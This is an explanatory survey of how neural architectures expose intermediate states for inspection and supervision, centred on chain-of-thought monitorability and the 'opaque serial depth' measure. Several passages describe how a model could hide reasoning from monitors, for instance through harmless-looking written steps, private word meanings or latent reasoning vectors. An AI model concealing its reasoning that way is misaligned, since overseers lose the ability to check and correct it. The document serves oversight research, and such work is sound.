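# Which Neural Architectures Expose Intermediate Computation for Inspection and Supervision

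## What counts as exposing intermediate computation

A neural network computes its output from an input in a long series of arithmetic steps. An intermediate state is any value that the network computes along the way and passes on to later steps. A large network produces millions of these values for each input, and they have no labels. Some architectures make them easier to interpret because the layout determines where a given partial result should be. An engineer can sometimes also train the network to produce the correct result there. Recurrent networks, networks with an external memory, and networks built from modules best fit this description.

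### Why the values inside carry no labels

The input to a network is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A layer multiplies this vector by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new vector to the next layer. Language models first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token its own vector. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer moves information between token positions (a step called attention), transforms the vector at each position, and adds the results to the existing vectors.

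Training sets the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that the field still builds on. Run the network on examples, and measure the total error

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum (y_j - d_j)^2,$$

where $y_j$ is the value of an output unit and $d_j$ the value it should have had. Then work out how $E$ changes with each weight $w$, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$. Repeating this many times is gradient descent. The targets $d_j$ exist only for the output. In between lie the hidden units, "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

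Hidden units can still learn to represent interpretable features. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt"), it had to name the relative. The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and carried no information about nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the other four right. Of the six hidden units that encoded people, one mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. No one had specified these features, and the researchers found them only by drawing the weights.

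Forty years later, the position is much the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, not what they learn". Inspecting networks has become harder, though, because single units in large models often respond to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

### One story in three architectures

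Here is a two-sentence story followed by a question: *Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the garden. Where is the ball?* The answer is the garden, although neither sentence gives the ball's location. A reader infers this from an intermediate fact, that Mary has the ball.

The story follows a pattern from the bAbI tasks, 20 kinds of short reading test from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). A program generates the stories by simulating a world of people, rooms and objects, so it can also label which sentences each answer depends on. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015) reprints a nearly identical story about Mary and a football, in which the answer "garden" comes with the numbers of the two sentences that justify it. Because the correct intermediate steps are known for this kind of problem, we can ask where each architecture would store them.

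A recurrent network reads the story one piece at a time and carries a single vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the same weights at every step. When the question arrives, $h$ is all that remains of the story. If the network can answer such questions reliably, the hidden state after the first sentence must contain something equivalent to "Mary has the ball". That narrows the search to one vector, but no particular number in the vector belongs to the ball. Two newer designs share this property. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times to each token, and a model with latent reasoning carries out its steps in vectors where other models would write text. (Researchers also use "hidden state" for a transformer's internal vector at one token and layer.)

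*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that stores each sentence $i$ in an external memory as a separate vector $m_i$ and turns the question into a vector $u$. The network compares $u$ with every stored sentence and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, $p_i = \mathrm{Softmax}(u^T m_i)$. It then sums a second set of sentence vectors $c_i$, weighted by $p_i$, to get $o = \sum_i p_i c_i$, adds $o$ to $u$, and repeats the process. Each round is called a "hop". A person can read the weights $p_i$ directly, and the paper prints them for a story in which John takes the milk and then moves to the hallway. On the first hop, 0.88 of the weight fell on "John took the milk there", and on the second hop all of it did. On the third hop, all the weight fell on "John moved to the hallway", and the network answered "hallway".

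For Mary's story, the weights show only which sentence the network fetched, so we can't read the same path from them. The fact that Mary has the ball would be in the updated $u$, which is another unlabelled vector. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that $u$ acts as a recurrent network's hidden state.

Networks built from modules divide the work among parts with fixed interfaces. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues write in *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) that the tightly connected components of a modular system correspond to the functions they perform. Ordinary training does not reliably produce this correspondence. Research that the paper reviews found that ordinary networks tend not to reuse a sub-network for similar sub-tasks, so designers impose the division themselves. The model in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019) has modules such as "find", "relocate" and "count".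 The first two output a weight for each word of the passage, and "count" outputs a probability for each number from 0 to 9.

*Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2019) contains a version of "relocate" that suits Mary's story. "Find" would search for the ball and put its weight on words in the first sentence, ideally on "Mary". "Relocate" would then use those weights to average the word vectors into what the paper calls a bridge entity, and search again with the result, which should lead to "garden". The intermediate fact passes between the two modules in a form that a person can print next to the text.

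### Reading a state and training on it

Inspection means reading a state that the network has already computed, while supervision means giving the network a correct value to train towards. The same labels can serve either purpose. A researcher with labels for who holds the ball after each sentence of a story can leave the network unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the holder from an intermediate state. The researcher can also use the labels to train the network itself. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) did this by giving a language model the state of the world during training only. Tracking improved significantly, and one could then get the state with an ordinary text prompt instead of a probe.

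Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning, as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) defines them. In the Mary example, a network that always answers with the last room mentioned earns the full outcome reward for "garden", and will keep earning it until it is tested on a story in which she drops the ball before she leaves. Step supervision trains the network on the correct values of its intermediate states as well as on the answer, so it would penalise this shortcut from the start.

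Results from memory networks give a rough idea of how much such labels help. Weston and colleagues trained a memory network with labels marking the relevant sentences, and it made no errors on two-fact stories after 1,000 training problems. The best memory network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on answers alone got 8.3% wrong, and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, got 80% wrong. With 10,000 problems, the answer-only memory network's error rate fell to 0.3%, while the LSTM did not improve. The two memory networks differ in more than their labels, so the comparison does not isolate the labels' effect, but a suitable architecture with enough data seems able to replace most of what the labels provide on a task this simple.

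Language models can expose intermediate steps through a chain of thought, which is text that the model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. For example, a model could write "Mary has the ball" as one step. Written steps make process supervision possible but don't guarantee it. Every method in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used written reasoning, but some trained only on whether the final answer was right.

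*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of supervision for reward models, which score another model's solutions. The reward models were trained on the same solutions, and each then picked the best of 500 attempts at a mathematics problem. Process supervision gave the best results at every amount of training data. Checking final answers gave the worst, which the paper attributes to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

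### The 2019 proposal to train on the inside of programs

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed using the intermediate steps of conventional computer programs, which are correct and in nearly unlimited supply. Iterated distillation and amplification is a training scheme for tasks that are too hard for people to demonstrate or grade. The network learns to break a hard task into easier ones (8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, say), solves those, and combines the results, a process called amplification. In distillation, it trains on its own combined answers until it can do the harder task in one go.

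One of the three projects in the proposal would train networks on execution traces, which record the procedures a program calls as it runs. The network would learn to reproduce the program's internal behaviour as well as its answers. Some networks like this already existed for tasks such as addition and sorting. Evans and colleagues thought that a network that had learned the steps might generalise better, for instance to larger inputs than it trained on, and that it could combine a program's discrete, nested procedures with a neural network's pattern recognition. They also wanted a framework general enough to learn later from human decompositions, written in natural language, of tasks for which nobody can write down the algorithm.

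Many people now care about the subject because of oversight, which is not on that list of motives. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that finding an intention the outputs do not show requires looking inside the model.

In this proposal, amplification spreads a computation over many calls to the network, each with a subproblem and an answer that a person could check. Distillation replaces these calls with a single one, so the subproblems no longer appear anywhere for a person to inspect. Evans and colleagues also expected distillation to introduce errors, especially on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested returning to the slower, amplified computation when the distilled one was likely to fail.

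### Where is it, what does it mean, does the output depend on it?

An intermediate state counts as exposed here if its location is known, a person can state its meaning, and the output depends on it. More states than one might expect meet only some of these conditions.

Besides probes, researchers look for location and meaning with the logit lens, which passes an internal vector through the model's own output layer to see which words score highest. It is quick, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on several models. To test dependence, researchers must change the state and check whether the output changes as the supposed meaning implies. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for non-experts, shows both methods on one example. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France"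 first and "Paris" third. Copying that vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

We may be unable to say what a single neuron means even when we know its exact location and have proven that it has an effect. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts activate it strongly and intervening on it changes the behaviour tied to each.

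A state can also have a location and a meaning without affecting the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that linguistic properties can be "incidentally encoded even when not needed" for the task. Modular networks can have a related problem, leakage, in which information bypasses the readable state. The network in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) includes a module that predicts the answer directly from the passage, with no explicit reasoning steps. If the answer comes from that module, the map produced by the "find" module doesn't explain it, even if the map is easy to read.

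A probe can mislead in several ways, one of which is to suggest the wrong location for a computation. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) took a language model's internal vectors as it read bAbI stories and trained a decoder to predict where each person was and who held each object. A fixed rule then placed every held object with its holder, which gave 98.1% accuracy on object locations. But the decoder scored 98.5% when given only the raw input vectors of the current sentence, with no context from the model, so it could do the tracking by itself.

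In other cases the meaning is clear and the answer must depend on the fact, but the fact is not where one would look. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on stories about objects moving in and out of boxes. In one 13-billion-parameter model, probes at the last token before the answer stayed below 30% accuracy at identifying which box held each mentioned object (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90% (chance was 50%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the models keep no running record of the world and gather the relevant facts only when they reach the question. For Mary's story, this would mean that a search for "Mary has the ball" after the first sentence could fail even in a model that answers correctly.

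Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, came closer to three positive answers. They used stories about beakers of coloured liquid, and a linear probe could often read a beaker's final contents from the vectors at its first mention. They then took a story in which someone empties the first beaker and replaced the vectors for the second beaker with those from a story in which someone empties the second. Neither story described both beakers as empty, but after the replacement the models' continuations fitted two empty beakers more often, rising from 37.9% to 75.4% in T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% in BART. However, the T5 probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of cases.

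Architecture may explain part of the difference from Tang and colleagues' results. T5 and BART encode a passage in both directions, so the vector at a beaker's first mention can contain information about what happens to the beaker later. The models tested on the boxes task process text from left to right, so later text cannot change an earlier vector.

A state that meets all three criteria is still only one point in a longer computation. The network may do a great deal or very little before the next readable state. The length of the longest stretch between readable states is called opaque serial depth.

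## How to measure the computation between readable points

The measure grew out of an argument about how information moves in a transformer. A language model writes one token per forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. Information moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. The bottom layers can therefore use a result from the top layers only after the model has written a token and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must pass through the written text at some point.

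Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory. They argue that a transformer must use it for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The need to write comes from the architecture, but the text is readable because models trained on human text tend to use words as people do. Nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a model could write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating reasoning inside its layers. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

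The argument doesn't define "sufficiently long". To define it, we need a way to count the steps a network can take between one readable state and the next.

### Counting operations in a circuit

Layers are a poor unit for measuring the computation between readable points, because it is unclear whether a normalisation step counts as its own layer or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simpler one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a concept from computational complexity theory.

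A circuit splits a calculation into small operations, each done by a gate. Here, a gate either combines two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller) or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that work in parallel don't add to the depth, so a shallow circuit can still do a lot of work. Adding $n$ numbers takes a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because the gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

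Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition takes the shallowest. For a network with weights $\theta$ and $S$ parameters,

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C \text{ of size } \text{poly}(S)} \; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P).$$

The limit on size excludes a giant lookup table with the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but astronomically large.

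Opaque serial depth is measured on a circuit of the whole computation, including every place where an output becomes an input again. It is the length of the longest path to a gate whose value people can read from another such gate or the input, with no readable gate in between. In an ordinary language model, every written token is a readable gate, so an answer of 10,000 tokens has no greater opaque serial depth than the single pass that produces its last token.

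Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code describes one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small example with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 operation) and applies the ReLU (1). Depth: 2.
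- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1, since the multiplications run in parallel), adds the four products (2), and applies the ReLU (1). Depth: 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2). Depth: 3.

The total is 9, and all of it is opaque, because only the input and the output are readable. If we could read all four units of the second hidden layer, the longest opaque path would fall to 6, but if we could read only three, it would stay at 9, because a path would still run through the fourth. Leakage has the same effect in any architecture, so a readable state shortens the opaque path only if nothing important bypasses it.

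For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same arithmetic gives upper bounds on depth of 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion, each at its maximum context length. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens and add 169 operations each. The other four attend to the whole context of $T$ tokens and add $151 + 2\log_2 T$ each. Reading the input and producing the output add 48 more, so the total is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$. Doubling the context length therefore adds only eight operations, and going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters raises the bound by a factor of only 2.6.

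Counting depth by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates it from a model's code in seconds. It overestimates by about 28% on the Gemma 3 models because the code isn't written to minimise depth. They also tried the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, which uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters per token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models.

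That evidence is weak. The mixture model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and ran at 128,000 tokens. Adjusting for layers alone would reduce 11,268 to about 6,600. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later used the same program and got the opposite result, with 21,235 for a Gemma 4 mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters and only 13,750 for an ordinary Gemma 4 with 31 billion. The mixture's code sorts tokens by expert to save time and then undoes the sort, and the program counts both operations although neither affects the model's output. An expert adds about as much depth as the ordinary sub-network it replaces, so a mixture is shallower only if its designers used parameters for experts that they would otherwise have used for layers.

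### How depth grows in each architecture

The same method shows how depth changes as a model grows. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the width of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens, and $T_{cot}$ the number of latent reasoning steps. The last column of the table gives values for $L = 30$, $D = 4{,}096$ and $T = 8{,}192$, ignoring constant factors.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
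| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 750 |
| Recurrent layers instead of attention | $(L + T)\log D$ | about 99,000 |
| Continuous latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D)$ | 750,000 |
| Text diffusion, every draft readable | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 750 |
| Persistent black-box memory | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | none |

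In the transformer, each of the 30 layers sums over the context (13 rounds) and over the width of a vector (12 rounds), for a total of 30 × 25 = 750 rounds. With recurrent layers, a path can go up one layer or across to the next token, but it still cannot return to a lower layer, so it has at most 30 + 8,192 steps of 12 operations each. In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model's final vector goes back into the first layer in place of a written token. A path can then go through all the layers again at every step, which multiplies the depth of one pass by 1,000.

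A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several steps. If people can read each draft, the depth of computation between readable points is the depth of one revision. Otherwise, it is the figure in the table times the number of revisions.

The last row covers a memory that stores vectors and persists from one query to the next. The model can fetch a vector, work on it and put it back, and repeat this during the next query, so the hidden computation behind a stored item can keep growing for as long as the memory exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one could bound this computation by counting writes, but they expect the resulting number to be too high to be reassuring. A memory of readable text adds nothing to the depth, and some vector memories add only a limited amount. The memory network that answered questions about John and the milk refilled its memory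 for each story and read it three times, which adds only the depth of three look-ups.

The ratios in the table matter more than the individual figures. For Gemma 3 1B at full context, the transformer formula gives 676, while the detailed count gives 4,490 because every layer performs several sums and many smaller operations.

The recurrent row also overstates the depth of some recurrent models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses Mamba, a language model that carries a hidden state from token to token. Its state update is linear, so a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, as in a long sum, and reach the same result in far fewer rounds. The definition is based on the shallowest circuit, regardless of how the model actually runs, so Mamba comes out only moderately deeper than a transformer. A classic recurrent network applies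 a nonlinear function at every step, which rules out this shortcut.

### Which states count as readable

Everything so far depends on someone marking which gates are readable. In the latent reasoning example, marking the 1,000 intermediate vectors as readable would bring the measurement back down from 750,000 to 750.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "readable" has no precise definition, but they suggest two ways to judge whether a state is readable. One is to test whether people, or another model standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from the state alone. The other is to check how the state was trained. Its content should make sense to people if training directly pushed it to imitate human text or to look good to human raters, and other pressures were weak.

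DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows how much depends on the answer. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision hands on the current tokens and also one vector per position,

$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{\ell}^t)\, W_E,$$

where $\hat{\ell}^t$ contains the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary and $W_E$ the vector for each word. The result is an average of all the word vectors, weighted by how likely the model finds each word. If these averages are opaque, the longest path runs through all 48 revisions, and Engels and colleagues get an upper bound of 608,016. That is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If the averages are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut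 the larger number to about a third.)

To decide between the two figures, Engels and colleagues tested how much of each average the model needs. At every position, they kept the words with a probability of at least 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not drop. They then examined the kept words on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these words were the same as or similar to a word within ten positions in the final text. So most of what passes between revisions seems to be guesses at the final text. This is good evidence for the lower figure, but some of the words remain unexplained, and Engels and colleagues call their argument "not airtight". They also warn that heavier training on final results could make the same vectors opaque.

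A test like this requires a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a company could apply before training. They call a state natural-language-rooted if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining has taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code, data files and images count as well as prose.
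- Virtually all the tokens that can appear there got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from markers with an obvious function, such as the end of a text.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could train a model to translate each internal vector into a block of text and back again, and then present the text as a chain of thought. The text would look like language but serve only as a code for the vector. Sheffield and colleagues also require that training not send gradients back through the state, because small adjustments that suit the later layers may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

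This rule sometimes contradicts the other judgements. Some experimental models feed back a weighted mixture of several candidate words where an ordinary model would pick one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary words and only a few candidates matter in practice, but Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because pretraining never included such inputs. For a chain of 1,000 mixtures, the depths measured under these two views differ by a factor of 1,000. DiffusionGemma's vectors also fail the rule, regardless of what the experiments found. Sheffield and colleagues think such experiments are worthwhile, but they doubt that the experiments can replace a written chain of thought and expect them to work less well on larger models.

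In the other direction, the rule is very permissive. It still counts a model's written reasoning as readable if reinforcement learning gradually turns the text into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible, and because a legibility requirement would tempt companies to train the text to look clean, which could make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning. As a result, their figure describes only where a state's vocabulary came from. Separate tests are needed to show whether a person can follow the text and whether the output depends on what the text seems to say.

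### Objections to the measure

The computation between readable states can be shallow without anyone understanding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable state is a snapshot, and that the method that produced it may remain obscure. If one draft from a diffusion model contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", we know that the model changed its answer but not why.

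Engels and colleagues observed something close to this. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After four revisions, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three, it filled in the reasoning further down and corrected the answer to 8. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text was missing a step the calculation depended on. Every draft was readable in both cases, but following the reasoning required comparing many of them.

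Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that a written chain of thought usually does explain how the model reached its answer, because the model imitates how people write down their reasoning. They concede that their measure doesn't capture this advantage, and that a diffusion model could lose it while keeping the same depth.

Depth is also a crude guide to how much hidden computation a model does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures, each 100 operations deep. Each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They suggest excluding such cases by argument for now, and perhaps eventually weighting each path by the amount of computation along it. Depth can also understate hidden computation.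 A group of deep recurrent models that exchange vectors would have about the same depth as one such model running for the same time, but could do far more hidden computation. To account for this, they propose also counting the total arithmetic operations in any system whose parts communicate without readable text.

A further problem is that every published figure is an upper bound, and nobody knows how far each one lies above the true depth. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit numbers. This lets them merge operations and do more of them in parallel, and their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the earlier 4,490, for exactly the same model. Their rule of thumb for standard transformers,

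$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17),$$

gives nearly the same number, 1,976. For someone who wants assurance that a model's depth is below some limit, an upper bound errs on the safe side. It is less useful for comparing two models, as the two mixtures of experts showed.

In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including its new model Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check how either depth was counted. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, and put equal effort into tightening both counts. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence on how architecture and training affect what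 others can monitor.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, doubts that depth figures of the usual size provide any assurance. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) reprints his argument. Irving expected a company to defend a looped transformer by saying that it still writes a token now and then, with only a low-depth circuit in between. But the circuit complexity experts he had consulted agreed that a limit on depth rules out much only if it is "*very low*". Irving wrote that a limit in the hundreds "is a fake bound". Arike takes this to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform more than a hundred operations in a row.

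The theory supports Irving's caution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, such as planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, have no circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But this result concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger. It doesn't establish whether a circuit 4,490 operations deep can solve a planning problem of realistic size, and the base-2 logarithm of 8,192 tokens is only 13. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that transformers can track a changing state through a sequence, and determine whether two points in a network are connected, if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the context length. Under standard conjectures, a fixed number of layers is not enough for either task at unlimited length.

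Measurements on real models leave the question open. Joey Yudelson's forum post *Tentative claim* (2026) starts from a statistical fit, across 35 open models, of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without writing any reasoning. Doubling that length took 1.3 times as many layers or 4.2 times as many parameters. Yudelson estimates that recent models can complete tasks about eight doublings longer with a chain of thought than without one. Since $1.3^8$ is about 8, a model with eight times the layers could, on this reading, do without written reasoning what today's models need it for. Yudelson later decided that parameters were the better variable, which would make the required increase $4.2^8$, or about 100,000-fold. Larger models tend to have both more layers and more parameters, so a fit of this kind can't easily separate the two effects.

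There is also no agreed limit on the computation between readable points, and the effect of any limit depends on how operations are counted. According to Arike, Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, earlier proposed that an AI relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses it. Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 operations per pass, which would allow 250 passes without text. But the rule of thumb above gives GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth of about 8,000, so the same limit would allow only 12 passes.

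Sheffield and colleagues want to use depth to detect large changes in architecture, and they do not claim that a low depth makes a model safe. A rough count is enough for this purpose because the differences are so large. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by their measure. If past trends in scaling continue, they expect depth to double only every three to four years, whereas a switch to 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would multiply it by 1,000 at once. Irving's objection still applies to models already in use, which may be deep enough to do harmful reasoning unseen. Directly testing what a model can do without writing would address that objection better, but it requires a trained model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out.

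## Reading the hidden state of a recurrent network

A classic recurrent network has high opaque serial depth only if nobody can read the vector it carries from one step to the next. Researchers have read this vector in some networks, using several quite different methods.

In the simplest recurrent network, the update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ has the form

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $W$ and $U$ are learned weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Since $h_t$ is all that remains of the earlier inputs, there is one place to look at every step, and it stays the same size however long the input gets. A transformer has no such place, because each token can draw on the vectors of all earlier tokens.

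The architecture doesn't determine what the numbers in the hidden state mean. The output stays the same if you swap two units along with all their weights, or if you reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. The arrangement a network learns depends on its random starting weights, and training can also spread a single fact over many units.

The LSTM carries a second vector, $c_t$, whose entries are called cells:

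$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $g_t$ is the proposed new content, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates. The network computes the gates' values, which lie between 0 and 1, from its input and previous hidden state. A cell keeps its value for as long as $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ stays near 0, so cells are a natural place to look for memories. The GRU is a similar but simpler architecture with fewer gates.

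### Looking at one unit at a time

The most direct method is to track the value of a single cell while the network reads. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100 characters.

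There is indirect evidence that the network relies on cells like these. Lines in the novel are about 70 characters long, and the LSTM predicted line breaks far better than a model that saw only the last 20 characters. Something in the network must track the distance from the last break, and the line cell is the obvious candidate. Karpathy and colleagues did not change the cell's value to see whether the predicted line breaks moved, so it remains unproven that the predictions depend on this cell.

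The bigger problem is coverage, since Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of the cells had an interpretable pattern of this kind. The method also depends on a person noticing the pattern, and it will miss anything several cells store together.

*LSTMVis* (2016) is a visual tool for exploring recurrent networks, starting from a user's guess about what the hidden units track. The user selects a phrase, and the tool shows which hidden units are active over it and where else in the text the same units are active together. In a test on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep, selecting the start of a stretch at depth four brought up several units that covered it, along with other stretches at the same depth. The tool can find groups of units this way, but only for a property the user already has in mind.

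### Extracting a finite automaton

A small example shows how a fact can be missing from every unit and still be easy to read from the whole state. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Two units, $a$ and $b$, are enough. Both start at 0, and at each step the network computes

$$s = a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + x_t.$$

It sets $a_t$ to 1 if $s$ is above 0.5 and $b_t$ to 1 if $s$ is above 1.5, and sets each to 0 otherwise. The answer is "odd" when $a_t - b_t = 1$. Starting from (0, 0) and trying both inputs at every state gives the following table.

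| State $(a, b)$ | Answer | After input 0 | After input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Neither unit alone stores the parity. After the input 11, for instance, $a$ is 1 although the count is even, and $b$ is 1 only when the latest input has just made the count even. But the pair takes only three values, and the table lists every move between them. Such a table is a finite automaton, which has a limited set of states, a rule for the next state given each input symbol, and an answer for each state. The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same answer now and after any further input, so a standard procedure merges them. The two remaining states, "even" and "odd", completely describe what the network does when combined with the rule that a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

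The states of a trained network are rarely so tidy, but they often form clusters. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned these clusters into an automaton as follows:

1. Divide the range of each of the $N$ units into $q$ equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into $q^N$ boxes.
2. Start from the box that contains the initial state, feed in each possible symbol, and record which box the network lands in.
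3. Whenever it reaches a new box, add a state to the automaton and continue from the first vector that landed there.
4. Stop when no new boxes appear, and merge equivalent states.

On the parity network, with $q = 2$, this visits three of the four boxes and reproduces the table. For a trained network, the result depends on $q$. Omlin and Giles tried $q = 2, 3, 4$ and so on, and recommended the first automaton that classified every training string correctly.

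Omlin and Giles tested the method on a random language that a ten-state automaton can recognise, using 25 eight-unit networks for each size of training set. After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of test strings that were 1,000 symbols long, while the automata extracted from them misclassified only 0.02%. This was a success for Omlin and Giles, who wanted the rules of the language, but it makes the automata a less reliable guide to what the networks do. The automata must have disagreed with their own networks on at least 4.5% of these strings. The networks' states became less stable as the strings got longer, and the automata do not show this.

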